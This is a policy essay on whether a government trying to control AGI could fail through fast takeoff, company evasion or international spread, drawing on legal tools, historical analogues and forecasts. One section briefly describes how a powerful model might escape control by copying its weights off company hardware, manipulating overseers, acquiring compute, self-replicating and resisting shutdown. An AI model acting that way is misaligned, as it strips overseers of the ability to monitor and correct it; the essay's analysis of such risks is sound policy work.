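# Could a government fail to control AGI? Fast takeoff, evasion by companies and spread across countries

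## What it means for a government to control AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, including research on AI itself. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, lead the effort to build it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons and space exploration, where states took the lead. Many people assume that a government that decided to take control of AGI would succeed. Others think AI could advance faster than officials can act, that companies could escape or obstruct control, or that research in many countries would leave any one government in control of only part of the field. This dispute is about whether a government's attempt to control AGI could fail, which is a separate question from whether control would be good.

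### AGI, takeoff, compute and weights

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg independently came up with it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). There is no agreed definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AGI to match the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, and measures AI systems with adapted human psychometric tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 57%, with an especially serious gap in long-term memory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, instead defines AGI as AI that performs most economically valuable tasks at or above human level.

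The definition of AGI matters to officials because it can affect which policies they favor. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which players recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. For the question of government control, the most important ability to include in the definition is AI research, because it could speed up the development of all the others.

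Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. AI that does AI research produces better AI, which then does the research faster. A takeoff counts as fast if it lasts months or less. Other writers define it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI, reserved "fast" for minutes to days, and called anything from months to years "moderate". The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses milestones that run from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

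A government that watched the economy for signs of takeoff could easily miss it. Sarma and colleagues note that capabilities could advance rapidly inside a laboratory before the company deployed anything, in which case growth figures would not reflect this until later. A government's response time is the time it needs to notice a development, decide what to do and enforce the decision. Its warning time is how far ahead of a takeoff officials recognise that it is coming, and is negative if they recognise it only after it has begun. If a takeoff lasts three months and officials recognise it one month in, their warning time is minus one month and they have two months left to decide and enforce.

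Developers train and run AI on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run it. Compute is much easier to control than weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

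A government can look for a training run by looking for a very large building full of chips, but finding every copy of the weights is harder. Training spreads copies across many chips and saves more along the way, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If the model is internal, meaning the company uses it but has not released it, officials at least know which company to approach, but no order can withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download it.

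### Control is not ownership

A government controls AGI if it can make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the system. It does not need to own the company or the intellectual property. Ordinary regulation does not give a government this much control, but a joint project with companies or allied states can, if the government holds at least half of the decision-making power. The same definition applies to older inventions, which allows some comparison with history.

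Two American deals from 2025 show that the size of a government's stake in a company can be a poor guide to its control over it. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) describes how the US government, in taking 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, apparently released the company from some of its commitments to build factories. This reduced the government's leverage even though it gained shares. In U.S. Steel, the government holds a "golden share", which reportedly gives it a permanent say over decisions such as moving the company's legal home abroad, cutting planned investment or relocating jobs, a power that an ordinary investor with a tenth of the stock would not have.

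*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, identifies the important decisions about AI as those over custody, release authority, access and ultimate decision rights. Custody concerns who holds and guards the weights. Release authority is the power to decide whether and when a model goes out to customers, and access rules determine which customers get it and on what terms. Ultimate decision rights determine who prevails when the company and the state disagree, for instance over what an army may do with a model it has bought.

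Nobody can count these decisions like votes. A government might approve every public release but have no say over what companies train, so it would miss a model that a company built only for internal use. Half of them is only a rough threshold, and deciding whether a real case meets it takes judgement. Still, a state that can only inspect models clearly does not control them, and a state that owns a laboratory may not either if it depends on unwilling staff for every technical choice.

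AI safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean that humans as a whole, rather than a government in particular, lose control of the AI. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a powerful enough model might escape even before its training ended, by copying its weights off the company's hardware, accelerating AI research until humans could no longer monitor it, or manipulating its overseers. Barnett considers systems that could acquire compute, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down.

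A government would lose control of AGI if a company defied it, even if the company kept a firm grip on its own model. Officials could also run an AGI project themselves, make every decision, and still find that the system did not do as they intended, which is the danger Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to prepare for. If people lose control of an AI altogether, their government has lost it too, so state control can also fail because an AI resists shutdown.

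### From visibility to nationalisation

The Cairo Review expects American control to grow in stages:

- **Visibility.** The state learns what companies are doing, through mandatory reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters.
- **Conditional permission.** The state gains access to frontier training runs, holds back certain deployments, restricts the release of weights and has a say over high-risk cyber or biological capabilities.
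- **Operational integration.** Laboratories develop classified systems, come to depend on defence contracts, and give the government priority in the use of their capacity. Selected models move into secure facilities.
- **Nationalisation.** The state formally takes a company over. The essay treats this as a serious option only if everything short of it has disappointed the government, or after a crisis.

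Visibility alone gives a government the knowledge it would need to make decisions, but no power to make them. Conditional permission lets it make some of them. If control means making half the important decisions, it probably begins somewhere in operational integration, well before the state owns anything.

Soft nationalisation means that the state increasingly directs AI companies while they remain privately owned. The essay *Soft Nationalization* argues that the United States will keep adding powers of this kind as its security concerns grow, and will take ownership only as a last resort. One reason is that a takeover would be disruptive. The leading laboratories are tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products, and The Cairo Review lists questions of compensation, liability, competition and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly. Another reason is that the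 state may not need a takeover. In a discussion of the essay, one of its writers remarked that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control.

The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalisation "is already underway". An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary channel for giving the government early access to new models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the unpublished framework which followed is voluntary in name only and amounts to a licensing system. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in one company after another, without clear rules. This is good evidence that Washington is willing to intervene, but weaker evidence of control, since a government can intervene often and still leave most decisions about what to train, and how, to the companies.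 The term "soft nationalisation" could also describe ordinary regulation, since banks and airlines file reports and submit to inspections without being considered nationalised.

### What the American tools do

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the broadest of the existing laws. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's note to clients, explains that the Act lets federal agencies put government orders ahead of a company's other work. It also lets the president pay to expand production and block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. The Biden administration used it to make AI developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the more drastic possibility that the government might compel companies to accept its contracts and then direct so much of the supply of compute to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier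 model. The text of the Act appears to allow this, though whether it would work in practice is contested.

The Defense Production Act no longer lets the president seize a laboratory, because Congress allowed its power to requisition property to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Most of the Act's remaining provisions need regular renewal. These lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A bill that the service analysed in August, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would extend them for another five years.

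Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) lists them among the tools a state already has for withdrawing access to frontier AI. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Emergency economic powers come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the law allows the government to freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The government can use it to cut a company off from foreign money, customers or suppliers, but it is poorly suited to a purely domestic dispute.

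A government can influence an AI company as a customer, by writing conditions into contracts or taking its business elsewhere. It can go further by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which marks it as a security risk and can exclude its products from defence work, including work by other contractors. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* recounts that in February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force changes in Anthropic's terms of service, and that the dispute ended with the department designating the company a supply-chain risk.

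Most of these tools stop, delay or reorder what a company does. None obviously lets officials direct research inside an unwilling company, and courts may narrow the tools further.

### State steering in China

China's government can influence AI companies through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory registration of models, purchasing, partnerships with state-owned firms and the allocation of compute. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". These powers give the government less reason to seize a company. People in Washington commonly assume that Beijing could nationalise its AI companies overnight, which the Cairo Review calls "partly true and mostly misleading".

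Nationalisation could also set Chinese laboratories back, because they depend on elite engineers, open research networks and commercial customers. A nationalised laboratory that lost its best people could fall behind however much state compute it received. The essay expects harder measures only in particular circumstances, such as a company becoming indispensable while resisting guidance, a crisis over Taiwan, or an American breakthrough that left China dependent on firms with the wrong incentives. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing and mandatory access. The essay sees a danger that supervision in China will gradually become heavy enough to stifle research, whereas in the United States it worries that companies will keep their autonomy until a crisis forces a rushed and legally improvised intervention. Its account of China relies heavily on official policy language,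 which is better evidence of what Beijing wants than of how companies respond to government pressure.

### Five conditions for success

Whatever tools it uses, a government that wants to control AGI has to notice what is happening in time, decide to act, have authority it can use, and be obeyed. It also has to reach every project that could produce AGI, or a system close to it, outside the government's control.

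| The government must | Fast takeoff | Evasion by companies | Spread across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in time | Leaves little time between the first signs and the result | Companies can conceal internal models or play down results | Intelligence services have to watch foreign projects as well |
| Decide | Cuts short debate and the gathering of evidence | Companies lobby, and the economy comes to depend on them | Officials fear handing rivals the lead |
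| Have usable authority | Leaves no time to pass a new law | Companies sue, or exploit gaps in the law | National law carries little weight abroad |
| Be obeyed | Orders may arrive after the decisive step | Companies refuse, stall or comply on paper | Foreign developers have little reason to comply |
| Reach every project | May leave only one project that matters | Companies move staff or compute abroad | Some projects lie beyond the government's power |

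Fast takeoff mainly threatens a government's ability to notice and decide, evasion threatens its authority and companies' obedience, and spread across countries threatens its reach. Barnett discusses many of the same problems, including untracked chips, company lobbying and states that refuse inspection, but with the more demanding goal of halting dangerous AI everywhere, which requires rival powers to verify one another's compliance. A government that only wanted to direct its own companies wouldn't need such verification, at least until a foreign project caught up. China's tools give it an advantage in authority and obedience at home, but they don't extend its reach to American laboratories.

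The government needs all five conditions to hold, so its overall odds can be poor even if the odds of each are moderately good. For illustration, if each had a 90% chance of holding given that the ones before it held, the chance of all five holding would be about 59%. This calculation understates the government's chances in a slow takeoff, because a government that failed at first could pass a better law or hire better inspectors and try again. In a fast takeoff, it might get only one attempt.

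The risks from the three routes don't simply add up, though, because a very fast takeoff may limit spread. One entry in the table describes how this could help the government. The leading project may pull so far ahead that no other matters, leaving a state with that project on its territory only one company to deal with. A slow takeoff gives officials time to act, but it also gives the technology time to spread. Someone who expects control to fail through both speed and spread has to explain how rivals would keep up with the leader, perhaps by stealing its weights.

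## The case that a determined government would prevail

If one company builds the first AGI on a government's territory, the government starts with a large advantage, because the company's leaders and most of its staff live there and officials know where to find them. People who expect the government to win add that states will want AGI badly, will see it coming, and already have enough law and informal influence to take charge of it.

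### Motive, warning and reach

States put national security ahead of almost everything else, and AGI would threaten it. An AGI could design weapons faster than people can, and if it could also improve itself, whoever had it first might stay ahead for good. A government that saw AGI as a source of power, as governments came to see the atomic bomb, would want to control it even if it had no concerns about AI safety. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, confidently predicted in the "IV. The Project" section of *Situational Awareness* that the US government would end up "at the helm", that the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his scare quotes), and that Congress would spend trillions on chips and power.

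Officials would also have to see AGI coming. If AI keeps improving fairly steadily, there should be plenty of evidence well before AGI arrives. Politicians may still miss it, but defence and intelligence staff are less likely to, because watching for shifts in the balance of power is their job. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting at which two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, discussed the warning signs of AGI with experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. They are only two of 535 members, and the US government's interventions in 2026 are better evidence that it has noticed AI, though they don't show that it would recognise the start of a takeoff.

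Supporters argue that existing laws are broad enough for the government to control AGI. They cite export controls, the Defense Production Act and the government's power to classify research that bears on weapons. They expect courts to read these laws broadly once judges take AGI seriously, and Congress to pass new ones quickly if the old ones fall short. Some also cite the Atomic Energy Act as proof that the United States can control a technology before anyone has made a weapon of it, but Congress passed the Act in 1946, the year after Hiroshima. The legal argument is stronger for stopping an AGI project than for running one, since few of these laws let officials direct research.

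Officials might not need to invoke these laws. Suppose two of them visit each leading laboratory and ask to follow its progress on a friendly, unofficial basis, mentioning that they would hate to see Congress or the president get involved. The company understands the implied threat and lets them in. As AGI gets closer, the officials ask for more, and by the time anyone proposes a formal takeover they already know the staff, the computers and the plans. This is plausible, but it depends on some agency acting early, and American intelligence agencies have good historical reasons to be wary of operating at home.

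A company that wanted to resist could hide its progress while claiming to comply, fight in court, or move abroad. Supporters of this view expect all three to fail. A secret project would stay secret only if everyone who worked on it kept quiet. If the company won in court, the government could change the law. If it moved abroad, the government there would take it over instead.

Critics reply that technology companies have power over politicians too. Google and Meta influence what voters see, and officials might plan a takeover using email that one of those companies carries. The counterargument is that OpenAI and Anthropic own no comparable media, and that a government relying on existing law has no secret bill to prepare. This is reasonable but incomplete, because Google is itself one of the leading AI developers.

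Supporters grant some exceptions. If laboratories in many countries are close to AGI at the same time, no single government can control them all. A very fast takeoff could happen before officials are able to respond, even if the whole government wanted control. And if an AGI escapes human control, it no longer matters who had authority over the company that built it.

With these exceptions, the conclusion is only that no company could permanently escape every government. A laboratory that moved from California to Abu Dhabi would still answer to a state, but the US government would have lost control of it. A company might also need to escape control for only a year.

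### A company against its host government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note its publisher describes as work in progress, reaches a similar view of companies from a much more extreme scenario. In this scenario, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, and the first project to get there pulls so far ahead that it becomes a de facto world government. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop rivals from building their own superintelligence.

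A private company, a single government or a group of governments could run the first AGI project. Forethought considers the company the least likely of the three to end up ruling the world, because its host government starts with far more hard power (the ability to coerce people by force). The government can also monitor the company and, once the company is clearly becoming very powerful, seize control of it or threaten to. Forethought therefore expects a private AGI project to become a government-led one anyway, though a hastily arranged one.

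A project that a government already leads has no such authority above it. Other countries could still threaten war, or withhold parts that chipmakers need, to get a copy of the weights.

A fast takeoff would weaken some of the government's advantages more than others. The government already has police and soldiers, but monitoring only helps if officials have arranged it beforehand, since they can't learn to read a laboratory's results in the week that they matter. The decision to step in has the narrowest window, because it has to come after the company's power has become obvious and before that power is too great to challenge. In Forethought's scenario, the project eventually reaches a point after which it decides what happens to everyone else. If the window lasts a year, the government can probably prevail by force, but if it lasts two weeks, the government may never get to use that force.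 Officials would have longer if the company needed a steady supply of new chips and electricity from outside, because they could cut it off.

### Nuclear weapons and missiles

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of governments trying to control a powerful technology. According to Vermeer's RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), some American officials expected to keep a monopoly on the bomb for the foreseeable future, but it lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. In the 1960s, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens of countries could have built or acquired them by now, but only ten have, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

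Control worked this well largely because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are hard to make, and inspectors can count them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the system that developed to control them, which includes export controls, international inspections, remote monitoring and serial numbers. Someone who has only read the physics poses little threat to this system because they have no material.

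The system of nuclear controls took a long time to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968, and much of the rest followed international crises. Governments also made mistakes. Vermeer thinks that Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons, although parts of today's controls also came out of it. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* adds that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

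The nuclear record is better evidence about limiting spread between countries than about controlling companies. The US government funded and ran the Manhattan Project from the start, so it never had to take the bomb away from a private owner. With AGI, it would have to take over, or at least direct, a project that somebody else had built.

Missile controls had a weaker effect. In 1987 seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members agree to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more, and their main parts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the regime among arrangements comparable to a proposed international agreement on AI chips. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile under American pressure in the early 1990s. North Korea, which never joined the regime, sold missiles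 to Iran and Pakistan.

Suppliers can slow a newcomer because missiles need engines and guidance systems that few countries make well, and because other states can watch the test flights. But the regime is not a treaty and has no inspectors, and one willing seller outside it can undo much of its effect. Satellite launch rockets also use much of the same technology, so a country can have a peaceful reason to want it.

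### Encryption

Until the 1970s, encryption belonged almost entirely to governments and armies. Then computers spread, and businesses needed to protect their data. Academics funded by the National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. This alarmed the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. According to Vermeer, the agency tried and failed to get the Foundation to stop funding the research. It then told a professional body for engineers that a symposium on cryptography would break arms export rules. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

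In 1979 the agency changed its approach and began discussing the issue publicly with academics. This worked for a while. The academics accepted that some research deserved a security review, and the agency accepted limits on what it could review. Over the next two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions and generally refused to let companies export strong ones unless the authorities could obtain a key. Meanwhile banks, hospitals and online shops came to need strong encryption, and American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors that had no such restrictions. The earlier consensus broke down, and in 1996 the National Academies concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Within a few years the government had dismantled most of the controls.

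Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world. But they did not stop motivated users, who were probably the ones the agency cared about most. They also made everyone less secure, because engineers wrote a deliberately weak "export-grade" option into common standards. In 2023, researchers were still finding vulnerabilities caused by this, in a radio standard that emergency services use.

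A lawsuit added to the pressure on the government. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose human-readable source code took up less than four printed pages. He did so partly to make a political point. The rules restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can work backwards from, and Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around a hash function. Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. It replied that Snuffle was a munition, and that he would need a licence for the code, his academic paper about it and a set of instructions in English.

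Bernstein sued in February 1995. A district court held in 1996 that source code was speech, and then that the arms export rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning censorship before publication. That December President Clinton moved the licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote new rules. In August 1997 the court struck down the new rules too, although its order did not take effect while the government appealed.

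In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit appeals court sided with Bernstein by two votes to one. It objected to how much discretion the export rules gave officials, who could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export would be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and an applicant could not challenge the final decision in court. Oddly, a printed book of source code could generally leave the country freely, but the same code on a floppy disk needed a licence. The judges compared source code to the equations in a mathematics paper and gave it similar protection. They left open whether object code, the version that a computer runs, would get the same treatment. The government never argued that publishing Snuffle, Bernstein's encryption program, would put the country in direct and immediate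 danger, a danger that might have justified a restraint.

Bernstein's victory did not last as a precedent. In September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Before the rehearing, in January 2000, the government exempted publicly available source code from the licence requirement. Bernstein kept challenging the remaining rules. At a hearing in 2002 a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them, and the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional, according to Bernstein's press release *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). The leading ruling protecting programs as speech came from a different lawsuit, Junger v. Daley, according to LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*.

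Both sides of the dispute over AGI can use this history. The government lost one decision after another and still kept its licensing system running for almost five years after Bernstein sued, which is longer than a fast takeoff would last. But it eventually gave way because business, much of Congress and the courts all opposed it. Someone who thinks that a determined government prevails could reply, perhaps correctly, that this government wasn't determined enough. But if every failure counts as a lack of determination, the claim can never be wrong and doesn't help predict what a real government would achieve.

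### Which precedent fits AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI to cryptography. Both consisted of algorithms, ran on general-purpose hardware and had many legitimate uses, so the paper suggested that governments might end up trying similar controls. Since then, training frontier models has come to require huge numbers of specialised chips, and the comparison with nuclear material has become more popular. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that advanced chips, like uranium, are expensive and countable, and come from a concentrated supply chain that gives governments places to intervene. Chips are harder to detect at a border, though, because they aren't radioactive.

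The nuclear comparison no longer holds once training has finished. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that uses the comparison, notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Stolen weights are a finished product, while a country that steals a bomb design still has to find the uranium. *Sovereign by necessity?* applies to open-weight models the usual lesson from encryption, that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy almost for free. A government therefore has its best chance of controlling AGI while building it still requires an enormous training run, and a much worse chance once the weights have been leaked or published.

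The same paper discusses satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China responded by spending tens of billions of dollars on their own satellites. The United States kept complete control of GPS, but GPS made up a shrinking share of the world's satellite navigation.

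### How often the US government has controlled new technology

Anyone can pick precedents to suit a conclusion, so it would be better to count more cases. Bill Anderson-Samways, an AI policy researcher, compiled a list of important innovations. A later analysis of that list, with some adjustments, covers 27.5 innovations between 1886 and 2023, from the computer to the first synthetic virus. It classes 7.7 of them as under US government control, again meaning that the government made at least half of the important decisions. The 7.7 is not a whole number because several parties shared some of the inventions.

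| Group | Innovations | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| War or cold war | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Billion-dollar projects | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The share shows no clear decline over time. The analysis counts a project as costing a billion dollars if it took up a fraction of the economy that would be worth a billion dollars today. Because AGI will probably be expensive, counting each expensive project three times raises the overall figure to 31%. Assuming ten years of cold war between the United States and China gives about 30%.

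These differences rest on very few cases. If the government had controlled two of the eight expensive projects instead of three, the rate would have been 25%, almost the same as for the cheaper ones. Two more government-controlled inventions in peacetime would have closed the gap with wartime. The list also leaves out some obvious candidates, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter.

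A reader objected to how some inventions were coded. The aeroplane counts as free of government control, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. So does the decoding of the human genome, although the government started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. The reply was that the labels are imperfect but reasonable on average, and that most of them come from Anderson-Samways, who coded the aeroplane by its inventors, the Wright brothers. The reader answered that by this standard AI could never come under government control either, since its neural networks go back to researchers who had little to do with the government. The US Navy did fund Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, which weakens the example. The defence for including inventions at different stages was that nobody knows whether the decisive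 step towards AGI will be a scientific breakthrough, a massive increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods.

That is a fair defence of the list as a rough guide to who will build AGI, but the objection about aeroplanes matters more to whether control could fail. Supporters of the argument expect a government to leave AGI to private companies at first and take charge of the industry later, when it needs to. When a government did this with an earlier invention, the list counts it as zero control.

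In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney later used a larger set of cases to produce a forecast. They showed 35 American innovations, in five overlapping categories, to six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of the past AI developments, so the base rate depends heavily on which category AGI belongs to. The participants then estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming such an AI is built in the United States by 2035. Their average estimate was 34%, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%.

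Participants gave only a 4% chance to the government nationalising a company midway through the work, and 3% to it legally compelling a company to build the system. These figures were low mostly because participants expected the government to choose less coercive methods that kept private talent available. Some also worried that the government would move too slowly, because AI that speeds up research might not attract much attention.

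The forecast in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* uses an even stricter definition than the earlier count. For a project to qualify as government-led, the government has to decide when training starts and stops and also acquire the finished model. A project would not qualify if the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it at any time, but let the company keep and deploy the model. It also would not qualify if the government took over the model after the company had finished it.

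The 28% and the 34% measure who builds a technology first, so neither is the chance that a government which tried to control AGI would succeed. The historical count does not distinguish inventions that the government ignored from those it tried and failed to control, and most of the inventions it did not control may never have interested it. The count also treats the atomic bomb as a success for government control, even though the Soviet Union had its own bomb four years later.

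To find out how often control fails, someone would have to list every technology that a government tried to control, whoever invented it, and record the outcome of each attempt. Encryption in the 1990s would count mostly as a failure, and American aircraft production in the Second World War as a success.

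## The case that a government could try and still fail

People who expect a government to fail argue from how AI spreads and how AI companies work, because there is no reliable count of past attempts. Officials might act only after the technology has spread. They might take over a company that then falls behind, or control everything at home while someone abroad builds AGI.

### Acting too late

Part of this debate began as a reply to Aschenbrenner's prediction of a state-led AGI project. In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Tabarrok (2024) accepted that AGI was coming and that armies would need it, but doubted that the US government would take over the industry. For example, every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private companies produce most of it. Nobody can build a B-2 bomber without particular engineers and blueprints, so the government guards the last few steps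 of production and leaves the rest open. Tabarrok expects the government to treat AI the same way if a model needs a lot of extra data and tools before an army can use it.

Readers on the forum LessWrong took this up. One pointed out that electricity never had a step that a government could stop its rivals from copying. AI does, because training needs advanced chips and, before long, a cluster costing something like $100 billion. Another reader, in the comments on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, gave a reason why a government might want control and still not get it:

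1. The first AI to alarm officials properly may be one that can already do AI research.
2. By then, adequate code, theory and models will be widely available, and there will be too much compute in too many hands for anyone to take it all down.
3. If the government shuts down the first company to build such an AI, everyone else will have one about a year later.
4. The government will not use that year well enough to dissuade the rest of the world.

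This spread could happen without anyone planning it. Companies first train a base model on a huge amount of data, then use further training to draw out particular skills. If nobody knows at first how to draw out a researcher's skills, companies may keep buying chips and building strong base models for other purposes. Once somebody finds the method, every company with such a model can use it. The reader thought a $3 billion training run might be enough.

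The argument allows for the government seizing the leading AGI project but still failing to control AGI because it doesn't reach the other projects. It therefore doesn't require officials to see a human-level AI and fail to seize it, which one person found hard to believe.

The reader also described a future in which control would work. In it, training an AI that can do many ordinary jobs, but not research, takes more than a year, $100 billion and 8 gigawatts of power, and an AI that can do research needs at least 100 times as much compute. The weaker AI would transform the economy and frighten governments, which would then have years to take control of the large clusters and even to halt improvements in chips. Nobody else could afford the stronger AI, which would cost $10 trillion or more. Better algorithms would lower the cost, but a fivefold gain in efficiency, about what the reader credited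 to the standard design so far, would only reduce it to $2 trillion. An opponent expected more from algorithms, citing Aschenbrenner's estimate that they provide about 40% of the growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for how efficiently developers use it). Algorithms are also much harder for a government to control than data centres.

Another objection was that an AI able to do long, complicated jobs would surely be able to do research too. In 2026, though, there is roughly such a gap between the two abilities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes models that work on their own for longer and longer. Yet in a test described in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. The US government also began to intervene before AI could do research unaided, which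 counts against the argument's first premise. But it has not used the time to take control of the country's large clusters, as the hopeful scenario requires. If AI that can do research arrives within a year or two, the early warning may not have helped much.

### Taking over a company that then falls behind

A government that acts early runs a different risk. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, assumes that the law will not stop a determined government, because the government can rewrite it. This makes the argument more interesting, since it grants the other side most of what it asks for:

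1. A leading laboratory stays ahead because of a small number of researchers. Much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down, and they can leave whenever they like.
2. A government can seize chips, replace a board and demand a product, but it cannot make researchers stay or do their best.
3. Coercion therefore slows the work and drives people out, while the threat of seizure frightens the investors who pay for the chips.
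4. A leading model is out of date within months.
5. By the time the government controls the company, the company is no longer at the frontier.

The essay supports the first premise with some inside detail. Laboratories have no formula for a good model. They choose settings for enormous training runs partly by guesswork, and some experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but had still not caught up when the essay appeared in early 2026. California does not enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. Many of the most important researchers are already so rich that another million dollars means little to them.

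An invented scenario that extends the real dispute of February 2026 shows how coercion might go wrong. The Department of War first demands and gets unrestricted use of a model it already has, but within three months that model is no longer among the best. The department then demands the newest model. Anthropic supplies it without the disputed contract terms, but the model refuses tasks that might help with automated killing or domestic surveillance, because its training built these refusals into its weights. When the department demands a version without the refusals, the company answers that no such product exists and that nobody can specify it properly, but the government wins the legal fight that follows.

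The company is weakened before the government has seized any chips. It takes twice as long as usual to deliver the new version. Staff stop working late and start writing documents to protect themselves. Over a month, three or four senior people leave, probably beginning with those who work on making models behave as intended, and their teams need reorganising. Investors, who had valued the company at about 25 times its revenue, now value it lower, although it has promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of compute.

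The government cannot let the company collapse either, because the big cloud providers depend on the company's purchases. So it guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats, reports and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff. Employees' shares lose their value, and those who came for the money leave too. Customers switch to better models, and the government is left in control of a company that has fallen behind.

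The essay goes through six kinds of pressure that a government could apply across the whole industry, and finds a weakness in each:

| Lever | What the government could do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | Redirect chips, power and data centres to obedient companies | New chips take months or years to arrive |
| Digital capital | Hand over datasets, weights and training methods | The most valuable knowledge is often tacit |
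| Money | Offer subsidies, loan guarantees and legal protection | Cash is not the main shortage, and the conditions slow work down |
| Governance | Take board seats and replace the chief executive | Researchers can still leave or work less hard |
| Talent | Use visas and security clearances to steer staff | Threatening visas may do more damage than any other lever |
| Regulation | Burden companies that resist | It does not make the favoured companies any better |

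Officials would also struggle to tell which companies deserved their help, because the benchmark scores and compliance reports they can see don't show which team is likely to be ahead in six months.

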